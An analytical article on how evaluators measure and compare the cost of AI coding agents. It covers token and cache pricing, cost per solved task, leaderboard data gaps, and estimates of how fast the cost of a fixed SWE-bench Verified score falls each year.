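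Epoch AI limits tokens instead, allowing two million uncached tokens and 20 million cache reads per task. After each turn, the harness shows the model how much of its budget is left, and an agent that exceeds the limit must submit its work as is. Epoch AI has seen agents reach these limits only in unusual cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop. Such a high limit has little effect on scores but lets a stuck agent run up a large bill.

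How much an agent can do within a time limit depends partly on the speed of the provider's servers. Vats and Golev stopped any attempt that reached 15 minutes, and ten of OpenCode's 50 attempts with MiniMax failed because they ran out of time. Some of those might have succeeded on faster servers with the same model. The limits also differed between harnesses, because Goose and OpenHands could take at most 40 turns while OpenCode had no turn-limit setting.

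The container's memory limit also affects the success rate. If an evaluator allows exactly the amount that a task specifies, a brief spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic ran the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of each task's limits to no limits, and success rates rose as the agent got more resources.

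### Attempts, errors and refusals

The cost of running an agent on the same task varies between attempts. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified four times each and found that the most expensive run on a task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases used 30 times as many tokens. Averaging over hundreds of tasks evens out much of this variation, but on a 50-task benchmark a few unusually expensive attempts can noticeably raise the average cost.

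How the evaluator combines repeated attempts matters even more. Artificial Analysis makes three attempts per task and averages their scores, so extra attempts make the estimate more precise without raising it. Some evaluators instead count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Under that rule, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would score 87.5% with three attempts, at three times the cost of one. Pairing a score from one rule with a cost from the other would misstate the agent's efficiency.

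Some attempts end because a server fails or a model declines the task. For question benchmarks and other general evaluations, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allows up to 30 retries after a server failure and withholds results affected by persistent failures. In the company's coding index, an attempt that ends in an error or exceeds the time limit scores zero. If the provider blocks a task on safety grounds, Artificial Analysis reruns it up to ten times before scoring it zero. If the model itself refuses and the attempt ends, the attempt scores zero without a rerun.

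Some agents respond to a refusal by switching to another model, often a weaker one, and Artificial Analysis scores the finished attempt as usual. That entry's score and cost come partly from a different model. The evaluator also has to decide how to count the cost of failed attempts. Vats and Golev count the tokens from every attempt, including those that ended in an infrastructure error. Artificial Analysis leaves an attempt out of the cost average if its records are missing, because counting it as free would make the agent look cheaper than it is.

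### Adding up the bill

Providers charge different prices for different types of token. The cost of a run is the number of tokens of each type multiplied by that type's price:

cost = (fresh input × its price) + (cache writes × their price) + (cache reads × their price) + (output × its price).

Fresh input is text that the provider processes without storing it for reuse. A cache write is input that it processes and stores. A cache read is input that it has already stored and can reuse at a discount. Output includes reasoning tokens, even if the provider doesn't show their text. Some agents report reasoning separately and others include it in their output count, so an evaluator has to avoid counting it twice. Artificial Analysis revised its token counting for this reason in August 2026.

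In an invented example, an agent makes 40 calls to a model. Its context, the text it sends with each call, starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 tokens a call. The input adds up to 40 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 1.96 million tokens, and the output totals 20,000 tokens. With caching, the agent writes only new text to the cache, which is 10,000 tokens on the first call and 2,000 on each of the other 39, or 88,000 in all. The remaining 1.872 million input tokens are cache reads.

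| Type of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without caching** | | | |
| Fresh input | 1,960,000 | $3.00 | $5.88 |
| Output | 20,000 | $15.00 | $0.30 |
| Total | 1,980,000 | | $6.18 |
| **With caching** | | | |
| Cache writes | 88,000 | $3.75 | $0.33 |
| Cache reads | 1,872,000 | $0.30 | $0.56 |
| Output | 20,000 | $15.00 | $0.30 |
| Total | 1,980,000 | | $1.19 |

Caching cuts the bill for this run to about a fifth with the same number of tokens, so an evaluator who ignores it would overstate the cost about fivefold. The error could be worse in a trend, because if an old result ignores caching and a new one includes it, the cost appears to fall by the same factor even if nothing else has changed.

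Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, checked a formula like this against real bills for Claude Code. As in the example, cache writes cost 1.25 times the normal input price and cache reads cost a tenth of it. The formula came within about 1% of the bill for a typical run. Over all 2,848 runs, it failed to account for 8.7% of the total cost, so the errors must have been larger in some of the more expensive runs. Cache writes and reads made up about 87% of the cost it did account for.

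The study, from the company PointFive, also shows why a lower token count doesn't guarantee a lower bill. One tool shortened the output of commands before it reached the model. This removed 38.4% of the tokens in that output, but the bill rose by 6.8%. The removed text had been a small part of the cost, and the agent sometimes took extra turns to recover what it had lost, each of which sent the whole context again.

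### Choosing a cache-hit rate

The example assumes that the provider finds all the repeated text in its cache, but some of it may have expired. The write price that Weinberger and Hozez used buys storage for five minutes, so the cache could expire while a slow test suite runs. If the cache in the example expired just before the last call, the agent would have to write all 88,000 tokens again, which would add about 30 cents, or a quarter of the bill.

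Even without long pauses, savings from caching can vary from run to run. *SWE-Replay* (2026), a method for reusing parts of earlier attempts, used explicitly stored caches in its cost figures because Gemini's automatic caching doesn't guarantee a predictable saving. Researchers can also use saved conversations to estimate the savings, but *Context Has a Price* (2026) notes that its own estimates leave out, among other things, each provider's expiry rules, charges for cache writes, and text that a busy server drops from the cache early.

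Artificial Analysis combines the token counts that the provider reported for the benchmark with a typical cache-hit rate for that model, measured separately, so that it doesn't rely on the cache hits in one run. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the company runs tests every six hours that include agents working over many turns. It records the share of cacheable input that the provider reports reading from its cache, and derives a representative rate from recent measurements. The company forbids providers from giving its test traffic special treatment.

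The cost of a run depends heavily on how much of its repeated input is read from the cache, because the rest is billed at the fresh price. The invented run costs $1.19 at a cache hit rate of 100%, $1.70 at 90% and $2.20 at 80%. Artificial Analysis adds charges for cache writes where a provider has them. It uses the cost recorded during the run if it can't reconstruct the token counts from the agent's logs, or if the model's price depends on prompt length.

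This method gives a reasonable estimate of what an ordinary customer would pay, and it doesn't depend on the luck of a single run. But the rate describes a model on a mix of tasks, so it presumably would be the same for a harness that uses the cache well and one that keeps rewriting earlier parts of the conversation, which prevents the provider from reusing them. The method is also recent. Artificial Analysis (2026) began to report cached input tokens in June and used live hit rates for its coding index only from November. Applying the method to older runs requires the cache prices of the time, which are often missing.

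### Cost per solved task

If two agents cost the same per attempt, the one that succeeds more often is better value. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by dividing the expected cost of an attempt, *C*, by the probability that it succeeds, *R*. If attempts are independent, an agent needs 1/*R* of them on average to get a solution, at an expected cost of *C*/*R*. This cost is infinite if the agent never succeeds. At a 50% success rate, the cached run in the example costs $1.19 / 0.5 = $2.38 per solution.

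Erol and colleagues define this measure for one task at a time. For a whole benchmark, evaluators usually divide the average cost of an attempt by the share of attempts that succeed, which can give a very different result from averaging the tasks' separate costs. Suppose every attempt costs $1 and the agent succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 10% on another. The benchmark-wide figure is $1 / 0.5 = $2, while the separate costs are $1.11 and $10, which average $5.56. The $2 is the average cost of a solution when the agent attempts both tasks equally often, and most of those solutions are to the easy task. Solving both tasks would cost $11.11 on average.

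Cost per solved task can favour a cheap agent that solves only easy tasks. The leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified Mini* uses 50 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks and calculates costs without cache discounts. SWE-agent solved 36 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for $463.90, or $12.89 each, and 12 with Gemini 2.0 Flash for $4.72, or 39 cents each. Gemini was about 33 times cheaper per solved task, but it left 38 tasks unsolved, and more attempts might not solve many of them.

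Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse because a random guess is sometimes right. On GPQA Diamond, Erol and colleagues had a small model answer at random, which cost about $0.0002 per correct answer. The best real model cost $8.07 per correct answer, mostly because that figure includes a human expert's fee for questions the model couldn't answer. Coding benchmarks have much less of this problem because a random code change almost never passes a test suite.

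Cost per solved task is the right measure when checking a solution costs little and a failed task can be tried again. In real work, a developer often has to review each attempt. If a review costs $10, the cached run costs ($1.19 + $10) / 0.5 = $22.38 per solution. A more expensive agent that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time would cost ($3 + $10) / 0.8 = $16.25. Without the review, the cached run would cost less per solution, at $2.38 compared with $3.75. Erol and colleagues suggest including such checks, and any damage from failures, in the cost of an attempt.

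Cost per attempt is better for planning a budget, since the user pays for failures too. It is also enough to measure a cost trend at a fixed score. If the cost of a 60% score falls from $1.00 to $0.20 per attempt, the cost per solved task falls from $1.67 to $0.33, also a fivefold drop. But if the new agent scores 75%, its cost per solved task is $0.27, a more than sixfold drop. Part of that drop comes from the higher score, so it no longer describes the cost of reaching 60%.

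### Costly failures and competing budgets

Fan and colleagues looked at how agents use tokens as well as how many tasks they solve. They followed three of the harnesses on one scikit-learn task and found that the input kept growing even when the agent was making no progress, which they call the "token snowball". They also suggest that old, irrelevant text distracts the model, which leads to more calls and more text, although they didn't test this separately.

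Failed attempts usually used more tokens than successful ones, because agents often continue after they get stuck. The most extreme case was SWE-agent with GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 1.9 million tokens on successful attempts and 8.9 million on failures. It solved only five of the 50 tasks, so it used about 82 million tokens per solved task, nearly all of them on failures. With Qwen3-32B, SWE-agent averaged 383,000 tokens on successes and 519,000 on failures. The scripted harness Agentless, run with GPT-4o-mini, used similar amounts on successes (54,000) and failures (58,000), because it follows nearly the same steps whether or not they are leading to a solution.

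Newer models have the same weakness to different degrees. Bai and colleagues compared 230 tasks that all eight of their models solved with 100 that all eight failed. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens on the failed tasks, while Kimi-K2 used about two million extra. Harder tasks would need more work, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the extra was wasted. But when the same model repeated a task, its more expensive attempts were not much more successful, and the agent viewed and edited the same files more often in them. Agents that give up sooner could therefore account for a large part of the fall in cost per solved task, even if they are no better at solving tasks.

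The choice of budget can also change which agent looks best. Fan and colleagues tracked how many tasks each agent had solved as it used up a budget, and turned the result into a score from 0 to 100%. An agent scores higher if it solves more tasks and if it solves them early. The budgets were two million tokens, 30 minutes of waiting for the model, and 30 minutes of local computing, such as running tests. With Qwen3-32B, the results were:

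| Harness | Tasks solved | Score on token budget | Score on model-time budget | Score on local-computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 48% | 46.7% | 29.9% | 30.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 38% | 37.1% | 33.1% | 37.9% |
| OpenHands | 34% | 22.7% | 30.7% | 32.7% |
| Agentless-Mini | 28% | 27.5% | 27.2% | 28.0% |
| SWE-agent | 28% | 21.8% | 19.7% | 27.7% |

Agentless ranks first on token efficiency but below AutoCodeRover and OpenHands on both measures of time. It writes many candidate fixes and tests, and running them takes about 12 minutes of local computing per task, compared with 35 seconds for AutoCodeRover. The provider's bill doesn't include that time. A developer who pays for tokens and can wait would choose Agentless, while one who needs quick results might choose AutoCodeRover.

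### Dollars, tokens, operations and time

Reporting the cost of a run in dollars allows comparison between very different agents and gives users the figure they want. However, this cost changes when a provider changes its prices, even if the agent does the same work, so it does not measure computation. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* uses pay-per-token prices and notes that many people use coding agents through subscriptions, so their costs may be quite different.

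Token counts don't change with prices, which makes them useful for comparing runs of one model in the same harness. They are less useful for comparing different models, because a large model uses more computation per token than a small one, and models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Adding all token types together also counts a cache read the same as an output token, though they cost $0.30 and $15 per million in the invented example.

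The number of computing operations would be the best unit for algorithmic progress because it depends on neither prices nor chip speed. A common approximation is two operations per token for each parameter the model uses. MiniMax M2.5, for example, has 229 billion parameters but uses only 10 billion for any one token. The table applies this approximation to the invented run, assuming that a cache read needs no new computation. The estimate ignores the computation needed to relate new text to the earlier context, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

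| Unit | Without caching | With caching | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $6.18 | $1.19 | 5.2 times |
| Tokens | 1.98 million | 1.98 million | None |
| Operations, with 10 billion parameters in use | 4.0 × 10^16 | 2.2 × 10^15 | About 18 times |

The three units give three different answers about the same improvement. For most leading proprietary models, outsiders can calculate only the first two.

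Artificial Analysis measures the elapsed time of the whole task, including the time that tools take to run. This is how long a user waits, but it also depends on network delays and server load. Fan and colleagues tried to remove these influences by fitting a formula to about 515,000 calls. The formula estimates 1.457 seconds per call, plus about 0.043 seconds per 1,000 input tokens and 5 seconds per 1,000 output tokens. It gives a total of about four minutes for the invented run. About 40% of that time comes from output, which makes up 1% of the run's tokens.

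The formula makes harnesses easier to compare but is less useful for measuring progress. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's speed for every model, so a model that generates text twice as fast as another gets the same estimated time if their calls and token counts are the same.

An evaluator who records the number of tokens of each type for every attempt, along with the elapsed time, date and prices, can report the cost in several of these units. Anyone can then recalculate the cost with another price list or cache-hit rate. If the evaluator saves only the total in dollars, nobody can separate a change in prices from a change in the agent's work.

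## Collecting enough runs with a known cost

Estimating a yearly rate requires many runs with a known cost, using models from different dates on the same tasks. Each run needs token counts and the prices that providers charged at the time. Costs are harder to find than scores. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an essay published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, notes that evaluators often publish a single accuracy figure and that most leaderboards don't show cost alongside it. Some leaderboards also leave out the results that a cost trend needs most. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, for example, lists only the best-scoring harness for each model, even if another harness scored slightly less for much less money.

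### How the MIT team built its dataset

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT had to combine two sources. Epoch AI's benchmarking hub provided each model's score and the number of input, output, reasoning and cached tokens it used. Artificial Analysis lists providers' current prices, but its price history isn't easy to get, so the team used the Internet Archive's saved copies of some older price lists, from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each model's token counts by its prices on each date to calculate the cost.

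When a model's price changed, the same run produced another data point. Suppose a model used 50,000 input tokens and a million output tokens on GPQA Diamond. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the run cost $10.10. If the provider later halved both prices, the dataset would gain a second point at $5.05.

The team obtained 138 price points for GPQA Diamond, from 93 models, but only 21 for SWE-bench Verified, from 19 models. Forty-five of the GPQA Diamond points are new prices for models already in the set, so they reflect price cuts but add no evidence about how much computation a question takes. About half of the GPQA Diamond points came from open-weight models. Epoch AI had run almost none of those models on SWE-bench Verified, so the team could not estimate a separate open-weight trend for coding agents.

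### Gaps in the price record

Many of the archived pages failed to load. If the only copies of a price list that load are from December and June, a January price cut appears in the data five months late, which is a large error in a record that covers 19 months. The archived pages also gave only the lowest input and output prices for each model, which occasionally came from different providers, but the team found that this made a negligible difference.

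Gundlach and colleagues removed models with a price of zero, which they took to be promotional offers. They also removed price increases, which usually happened because a cheap provider had stopped offering an old model. Removing the increases is reasonable for measuring technical progress, since the model had not become less efficient, but it leaves out the higher prices that anyone still using the model would have had to pay.

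Cached tokens were a bigger problem because the archived price lists did not include cache prices. On GPQA Diamond the team could ignore them, because models used about 20 times fewer cached tokens than input or output tokens, at about a tenth of the price. On SWE-bench Verified, cached tokens make up a significant part of the cost, so the team applied the providers' current cache prices to old runs. In support of this, they found only one proprietary model whose input or output price had changed during its life. Cache prices may have been just as stable, but the team had no historical data to check. If a provider introduced its discount after a model's release, using the current price would understate both the cost of the model's early runs and the later fall in cost.

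The team also had to drop runs because Epoch AI's records did not specify the model's version, or because the team could not match the model's name to one on Artificial Analysis. Where Epoch AI had run a benchmark 8 to 16 times, the team could see only the total number of tokens, so they divided it by the number of runs. This gives an average but does not show how much the cost varied between runs.

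### Why there are fewer runs of agents

GPQA Diamond needs no special setup, but SWE-bench Verified needs a separate container for each of its 500 tasks. Epoch AI calculated that the original container images took up 189 GiB, which it reduced to 30 GiB by sharing more files between tasks. Evaluators who build the images themselves may also get different software at different times, because the build instructions mostly don't fix package versions. Some tasks date back to 2015, and the packages they need may disappear.

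With its own images, Epoch AI could run the whole benchmark in 62 to 73 minutes on a machine with 32 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. Each run used 100 to 150 million tokens, or roughly two million a minute, which was possible only because providers gave Epoch AI high rate limits. The runs had a limit of 300,000 tokens per task, whereas Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.09 million per task in Vals AI's later runs, or about 545 million for all 500 tasks.

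At Vals AI's average of $1.29 per task, a full run of Claude Opus 5 costs about $645, compared with at most $25 for GPQA Diamond. Qwen 3.7 Max cost about $1,600 and Mistral Medium 3.5 about $2,000. Gundlach and colleagues also found that a full run could cost thousands of dollars. Most runs cost less. The 83 results for which Vals AI lists a cost total about $30,000, an average of $360 each. A company that tests models can afford that total, but it is a lot for a small academic group that wants one trend line.

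One run may not be enough, either. On Princeton University's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, one agent ran Claude Opus 4.1 twice on the same 50 tasks. The runs cost about $913 and $1,790, before any cache discounts, and scored 54% and 68%. The leaderboard is part of a larger project that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) describe in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. Repeating everything eight times would cost about $320,000, according to an estimate in the Hugging Face essay.

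Evaluators can save a great deal on static benchmarks by using fewer questions. According to the essay, one team ranked models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less computation, and another replaced 14,000 questions with 100 at an error of about 2%. For agents, the best method the essay found saves only a factor of 2 to 3.5. It keeps the tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. This preserves the agents' ranking but may not preserve their costs, because easy tasks tend to be cheap and agents can spend a lot on tasks they never solve. A researcher would have to use the same reduced set for every model in the trend.

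### MirrorCode

Many coding benchmarks limit spending to about $1 to $10 per task, even when the task would take a person weeks. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, allows far more. The agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and see some of the tests, but its version must also produce exactly the right output on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The best attempts passed 2,000 of gotree's 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. On one of the largest tasks, a single run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

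To put a model on the MirrorCode leaderboard, Epoch AI has it rebuild 15 programs in two programming languages each, with three attempts at each of the 30 tasks. An attempt can use up to ten billion tokens and take up to seven days. If the average attempt cost as much as the gotree run, the 90 attempts would cost about $22,600. Measuring a trend across 20 models would then cost over $450,000, and repeating the evaluations to measure how much the results vary would cost even more.

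MirrorCode is new enough that a trend could start under the current rules. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% when *The Epoch Brief* announced it in June 2026, leaving room for better models to score higher. But the original experiments covered all 25 programs, had no time limit and mostly allowed one billion tokens per attempt, so Epoch AI warns against comparing their scores with the leaderboard's. The 19-day run, for example, would exceed the leaderboard's time limit.

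### Public records that could enlarge the sample

Vals AI, Princeton University and Artificial Analysis have all published costs for many more agent runs than the MIT team had.

| Source | Models | Published cost | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, SWE-bench Verified archive | 86 | Average per task, for 83 of 88 results | mini-SWE-agent for 84 results, four other harnesses for one result each |
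| *SWE-bench Verified Mini* | 12 | Total per run, without cache discounts | Two harnesses |
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | 201 entries in May 2026 | Average per task, with cache discounts since June 2026 | Changed along with the benchmarks |

The Vals AI archive is the most useful of these for coding agents. It has 80 results that list a cost and use the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The MIT dataset has 21 price points. The archive also includes many open-weight models, such as those from DeepSeek. However, it doesn't give the date of each run or break down tokens by type. It also rounds costs to the nearest cent, so a listed cost of $0.01 could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 cents. That threefold range could distort measured changes in cost for the cheapest models.

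Vals AI's table also doesn't give version numbers for mini-SWE-agent, so its results may come from different versions of the harness. The official SWE-bench leaderboard, which uses the same harness, carries a warning that results from versions 1 and 2 are not necessarily comparable. Version 1 extracts commands from the model's text, while version 2 has the model issue them through tool calls.

Vals AI has also switched to a different harness. In mid-2025, its *SWE-bench Benchmark* tested ten models in SWE-agent, with at most 150 steps per task. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 65.0% at $1.24 per task. In the current archive, Ling 3.0 Flash scores 65.2% at $0.03 per task, about a fortieth of the cost, but these figures don't show how much of the difference came from the new harness.

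*SWE-bench Verified Mini* has fewer models, and its 33 entries include some models more than once, at different reasoning settings. It will not grow soon because Princeton University's *HAL* team has paused adding new models while it studies reliability, according to the project's home page. Its advantage is that anyone can download the full logs, including every call to a model. The logs are encrypted to keep scrapers from adding them to training data, but the home page includes instructions for decrypting them. A researcher could use the logs to work out which input was repeated and estimate the missing cache discounts.

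The Intelligence Index has many more entries. lmlearning.cn's copy of the ranking, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026), had 201 on 31 May, counting different reasoning settings of one model separately. The index mixes coding with science, general knowledge and office work, so its average cost per task is not the cost of a coding task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported averages from $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to $3.25 for Claude Fable 5 when it introduced the measure in June. Before that, it published the total cost of running the index, which The Decoder reported as $2,322 for GPT-5.2.

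The company also publishes results for the individual benchmarks, but it has changed the terminal tasks several times. It used Terminal-Bench Hard with a harness called Terminus 2 from September 2025 to June 2026, and removed a few tasks partway through. It then moved to Terminal-Bench 2.1, which had 89 tasks instead of 44, and kept the same harness. When it moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0 in September, it changed both the tasks and the harness. The company only started including cache discounts in its costs when it dropped Terminal-Bench Hard, so the costs from its longest stable period are less realistic. New versions of the index may also leave out old models. Globaia, a website with a chart of AI progress since 2023, stopped using the index in November 2026 because version 5 had rescored only the newest models.

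Combining these sources without adjustment could create a false trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70% at $0.81 per task in Vals AI's archive and 72% at $9.28 per task on *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a more than elevenfold difference in cost. The sources use different harnesses, settings and task sets, and only the Princeton figure is known to leave out cache discounts. Models that appear in both sources could help estimate the difference, but the gap may vary by model.

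### What evaluators should publish

Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish prices and resource use along with scores. For a result to be usable in a cost trend, the evaluator should publish at least:

- the exact model version, provider and reasoning setting
- the harness and its version, with any limits on tokens, steps, time or spending
- the benchmark version and a list of the tasks in the run
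- the date, result, elapsed time and number of tokens of each type for every attempt
- the provider's prices on that date, including those for cache reads and writes

The list of tasks matters because evaluators run different subsets of the same benchmark. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, because the other 16 don't work reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Evaluators should publish corrections to token counts as well as scores. In February 2026, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had miscounted reasoning tokens for Google's models. Such an error would distort the cost but not the score.

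Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page already divides the average cost into input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and answers. The EvalEval Coalition has created Every Eval Ever, a shared format meant to make records from different evaluators easier to combine, and software that converts the logs of several common evaluation tools into it. A record of one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified task would need only 500 rows, a price list and a description of the setup, and publishing it would cost almost nothing compared with the run.

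## Estimating the yearly fall in cost at a fixed score

Researchers use several methods to estimate a yearly rate from a set of runs with known costs. Depending on the method, the published data for coding benchmarks give anything from no clear fall in cost to a fall of more than a thousandfold a year.

### Following the cheapest model above a threshold

The most direct method is to choose a score threshold and record, at each date, the lowest cost among all runs that reach it. This price stays flat until somebody releases a better-value model or cuts a price, and then it drops. If it falls from *C*0 to *C*1 over *m* months, the annual reduction factor is

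*F* = (*C*0 / *C*1)^(12/*m*).

In a June 2025 test by Vals AI on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 65.0% at $1.24 per task, and no other model reached 50%. By September 2026, the two cheapest runs scoring at least 65% in Vals AI's archive each cost $0.01 per task. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 scored 71.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scored 88.8%. The DeepSeek model came out on 31 July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*), about 13 months after the Claude test. The price of a 65% score therefore fell by a factor of 124 over that period, equivalent to a factor of 86 a year.

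However, Vals AI switched from SWE-agent to the simpler mini-SWE-agent between the two tests. The switch hardly affected GPT-5's score, which was 68.8% with SWE-agent in August 2025 and later 69.0% with mini-SWE-agent.

The harness probably had a large effect on cost. The SWE-bench team (2025) ran mini-SWE-agent with a random choice between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 at every step. This cost about 30 cents per task, roughly midway between the costs of the two models on their own, so Claude Sonnet 4 alone must have cost less than 60 cents. If GPT-5 cost 27 cents, as in Vals AI's archive, Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 33 cents, or roughly a quarter of the $1.24 it cost in SWE-agent. The two tests also had different limits on each run, so the harness may not account for all of the difference.

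A fairer estimate uses only the results from mini-SWE-agent. The oldest model in those results with a score of at least 65% is GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 and cost $0.27 per task. The cost of reaching that score then fell to $0.01 per task in almost exactly a year, so *F* is about 27. Because Vals AI rounds costs to the nearest cent, the true factor could be from 18 to 55.

Fourfold cost differences between harnesses also appear elsewhere. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 (high reasoning) scored 54% for $1,600 in SWE-agent and 46% for $400 in the project's own general-purpose harness. In *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), where agents write tests that reproduce reported bugs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 48% of tasks at 3.4 cents each in a version of OpenHands, but on only 18% at 13.7 cents each in a version of SWE-agent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the OpenHands version was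 about 10% more expensive than the SWE-agent version, so a researcher can't correct every model's cost by the same factor. A fourfold drop in cost from a new harness multiplies *F* by four in a one-year record, but by only 1.4 in a four-year record.

The estimate also depends on the end date, because ending the record just after a large drop exaggerates the yearly rate and ending it just before one understates it. Xiaomi launched MiMo V2.5 in April 2026 (Xiaomi, 2026). If it already cost $0.01 per task then, a record ending that month would show the same 27-fold fall in only eight months, or a factor of 140 a year.

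The cost at a fixed score can fall without a new model. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026. Luna scored 93.0% at $0.04 per task in Vals AI's archive. If that cost reflects the new price, the same run would have cost about $0.20 per task the day before the cut.

### Choosing the threshold

The same archive gives very different rates at different thresholds. The table compares the cheapest run at the start with the $0.01 run available on 31 July 2026. All runs used mini-SWE-agent. The ranges account only for rounding.

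| Score threshold | Cheapest model at the start | Fall in cost | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | GPT-5 Mini, August 2025, $0.05 | 5 times in a year | 5 (3 to 11) |
| 65% | GPT-5, August 2025, $0.27 | 27 times in a year | 27 (18 to 55) |
| 75% | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025, $0.77 | 77 times in 8.5 months | 460 (260 to 1,240) |

GPT-5 Mini solved 304 of the 500 tasks (60.8%). If it had solved five fewer, the 60% row would start at GPT-5's price of $0.27, and the factor would be 27 instead of 5.

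The 75% row shows a different problem. At first, often only a large, expensive model can reach a given score, and the price drops quickly once smaller models catch up. Gemini 3 Flash scored exactly 75.0% for $0.28 in December 2025, which cut the price of that score by almost two-thirds in about a month. A record that starts when a score is new includes this early drop. It is also likely to be short, so converting it to a yearly rate magnifies the drop.

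A researcher can reduce these problems by choosing several thresholds before looking at the costs, following them over the same period and reporting all of the results. A single threshold would be enough only if every score became cheaper at the same rate. METR (2026) uses the term "expenditure at fixed score" for the least an agent has to spend to reach a given score. This measure would fully describe progress if each new generation of models needed the same fraction of the previous one's spending at every score. METR doubts that this holds, because new models also reach scores that older ones could hardly have reached at any price, so there is no earlier cost to compare with.

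METR's definition also assumes that the evaluator knows how an agent's score changes with spending, but Vals AI's archive has only one score and one cost for most models. SWE-bench (2025) gives more detail for a few models run in mini-SWE-agent, with limits of $3 and 250 steps per task. GPT-5 gained little after 30 steps, while Claude Sonnet 4 kept improving until about 100. An agent that scores 80% in a full run might therefore reach 65% at a much lower cost if the evaluator stopped it earlier, and the threshold method would miss this saving.

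Evaluators could estimate the whole curve from one set of saved runs by checking how many tasks the agent had solved after each step. METR warns that this gives the same results as separate runs with lower limits only if the agent doesn't plan around its limit. An agent told it has 30 steps may work differently from one told it has 250.

### One regression for all scores

With the threshold method, only the few models that set a new lowest price affect the result. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT instead used a regression, which fits one equation to runs with many different scores. The equation is

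log(price) = *β*0 + *β*1 × logit(score) + *β*2 × *t* + error.

The price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, and *t* is the date in years. *β*0 sets the overall price level. *β*1 measures how much more a higher score costs at a given date, and *β*2 measures how the price of a given score changes each year. With natural logarithms, the annual reduction factor is *e*^(−*β*2). The error is the difference between a model's actual and predicted price.

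The logit of a score *Y*, written as a fraction, is ln(*Y*/(1 − *Y*)). It is 0 at 50%, 1.4 at 80% and 2.9 at 95%, so the step from 80% to 95% is slightly larger on this scale than the step from 50% to 80%. Gundlach and colleagues chose the logit partly because a score can't go above 100%. They also cite evidence that scores rise with the logarithm of inference compute until a benchmark nears saturation, and follow an S-shaped curve as training compute grows. Together, these findings suggest a roughly straight line between the logit score and the logarithm of the price.

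In an invented example, *β*1 is 1, *β*2 is −1.5, and a run that scores 50% costs $100. A score of 73% has a logit of 1, so it costs *e* times as much, or $272. A year later, each cost is *e*^(−1.5), or 22%, of what it was, so *F* = 4.5. The 50% score now costs $22 and the 73% score costs $61.

The regression can use models that never had the same score, but it assumes that the cost of reaching any score falls at the same steady rate and that the relationship between price and score doesn't change. The threshold results above suggest that the first assumption fits SWE-bench Verified poorly.

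Gundlach and colleagues' main estimate uses only models on the price-performance frontier. They removed every model that scored lower and cost more than some earlier model, which left 13 of the 21 points for SWE-bench Verified.

| SWE-bench Verified sample | Points | Annual reduction factor | 90% interval | Share of price variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 13 | 4.7 | 0.68 to 32 | 63% |
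| All models | 21 | 1.6 | 0.37 to 6.9 | 16% |

At the lower end of the frontier interval, where the factor is below 1, the cost of a given score would rise by about 47% a year. At the upper end, it would fall to about a thirtieth of its previous level each year. The central estimate suggests that the cost is falling, but the data are also consistent with no progress.

The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, listing software engineering among the fields in which prices fell about five- to tenfold a year, although the conclusion includes the caveat that the SWE-bench Verified data are also consistent with no progress. Gundlach and colleagues described the trend more accurately in the abstract of a 2025 version, where they called it uncertain.

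### How many points a useful estimate needs

The frontier interval extends by a factor of 6.9 on either side of 4.7. Narrowing it to a factor of two would give a range of about 2.3 to 9.4, which would at least show that costs are falling.

On a logarithmic scale, the interval's present half-width is ln(6.9) = 1.93 and the target is ln(2) = 0.69, so the interval has to become 2.8 times narrower. Its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points, so the researcher needs 2.8² = 7.8 times as many, or about 100 frontier points instead of 13. The same calculation for the sample of all models gives about 93 points instead of 21.

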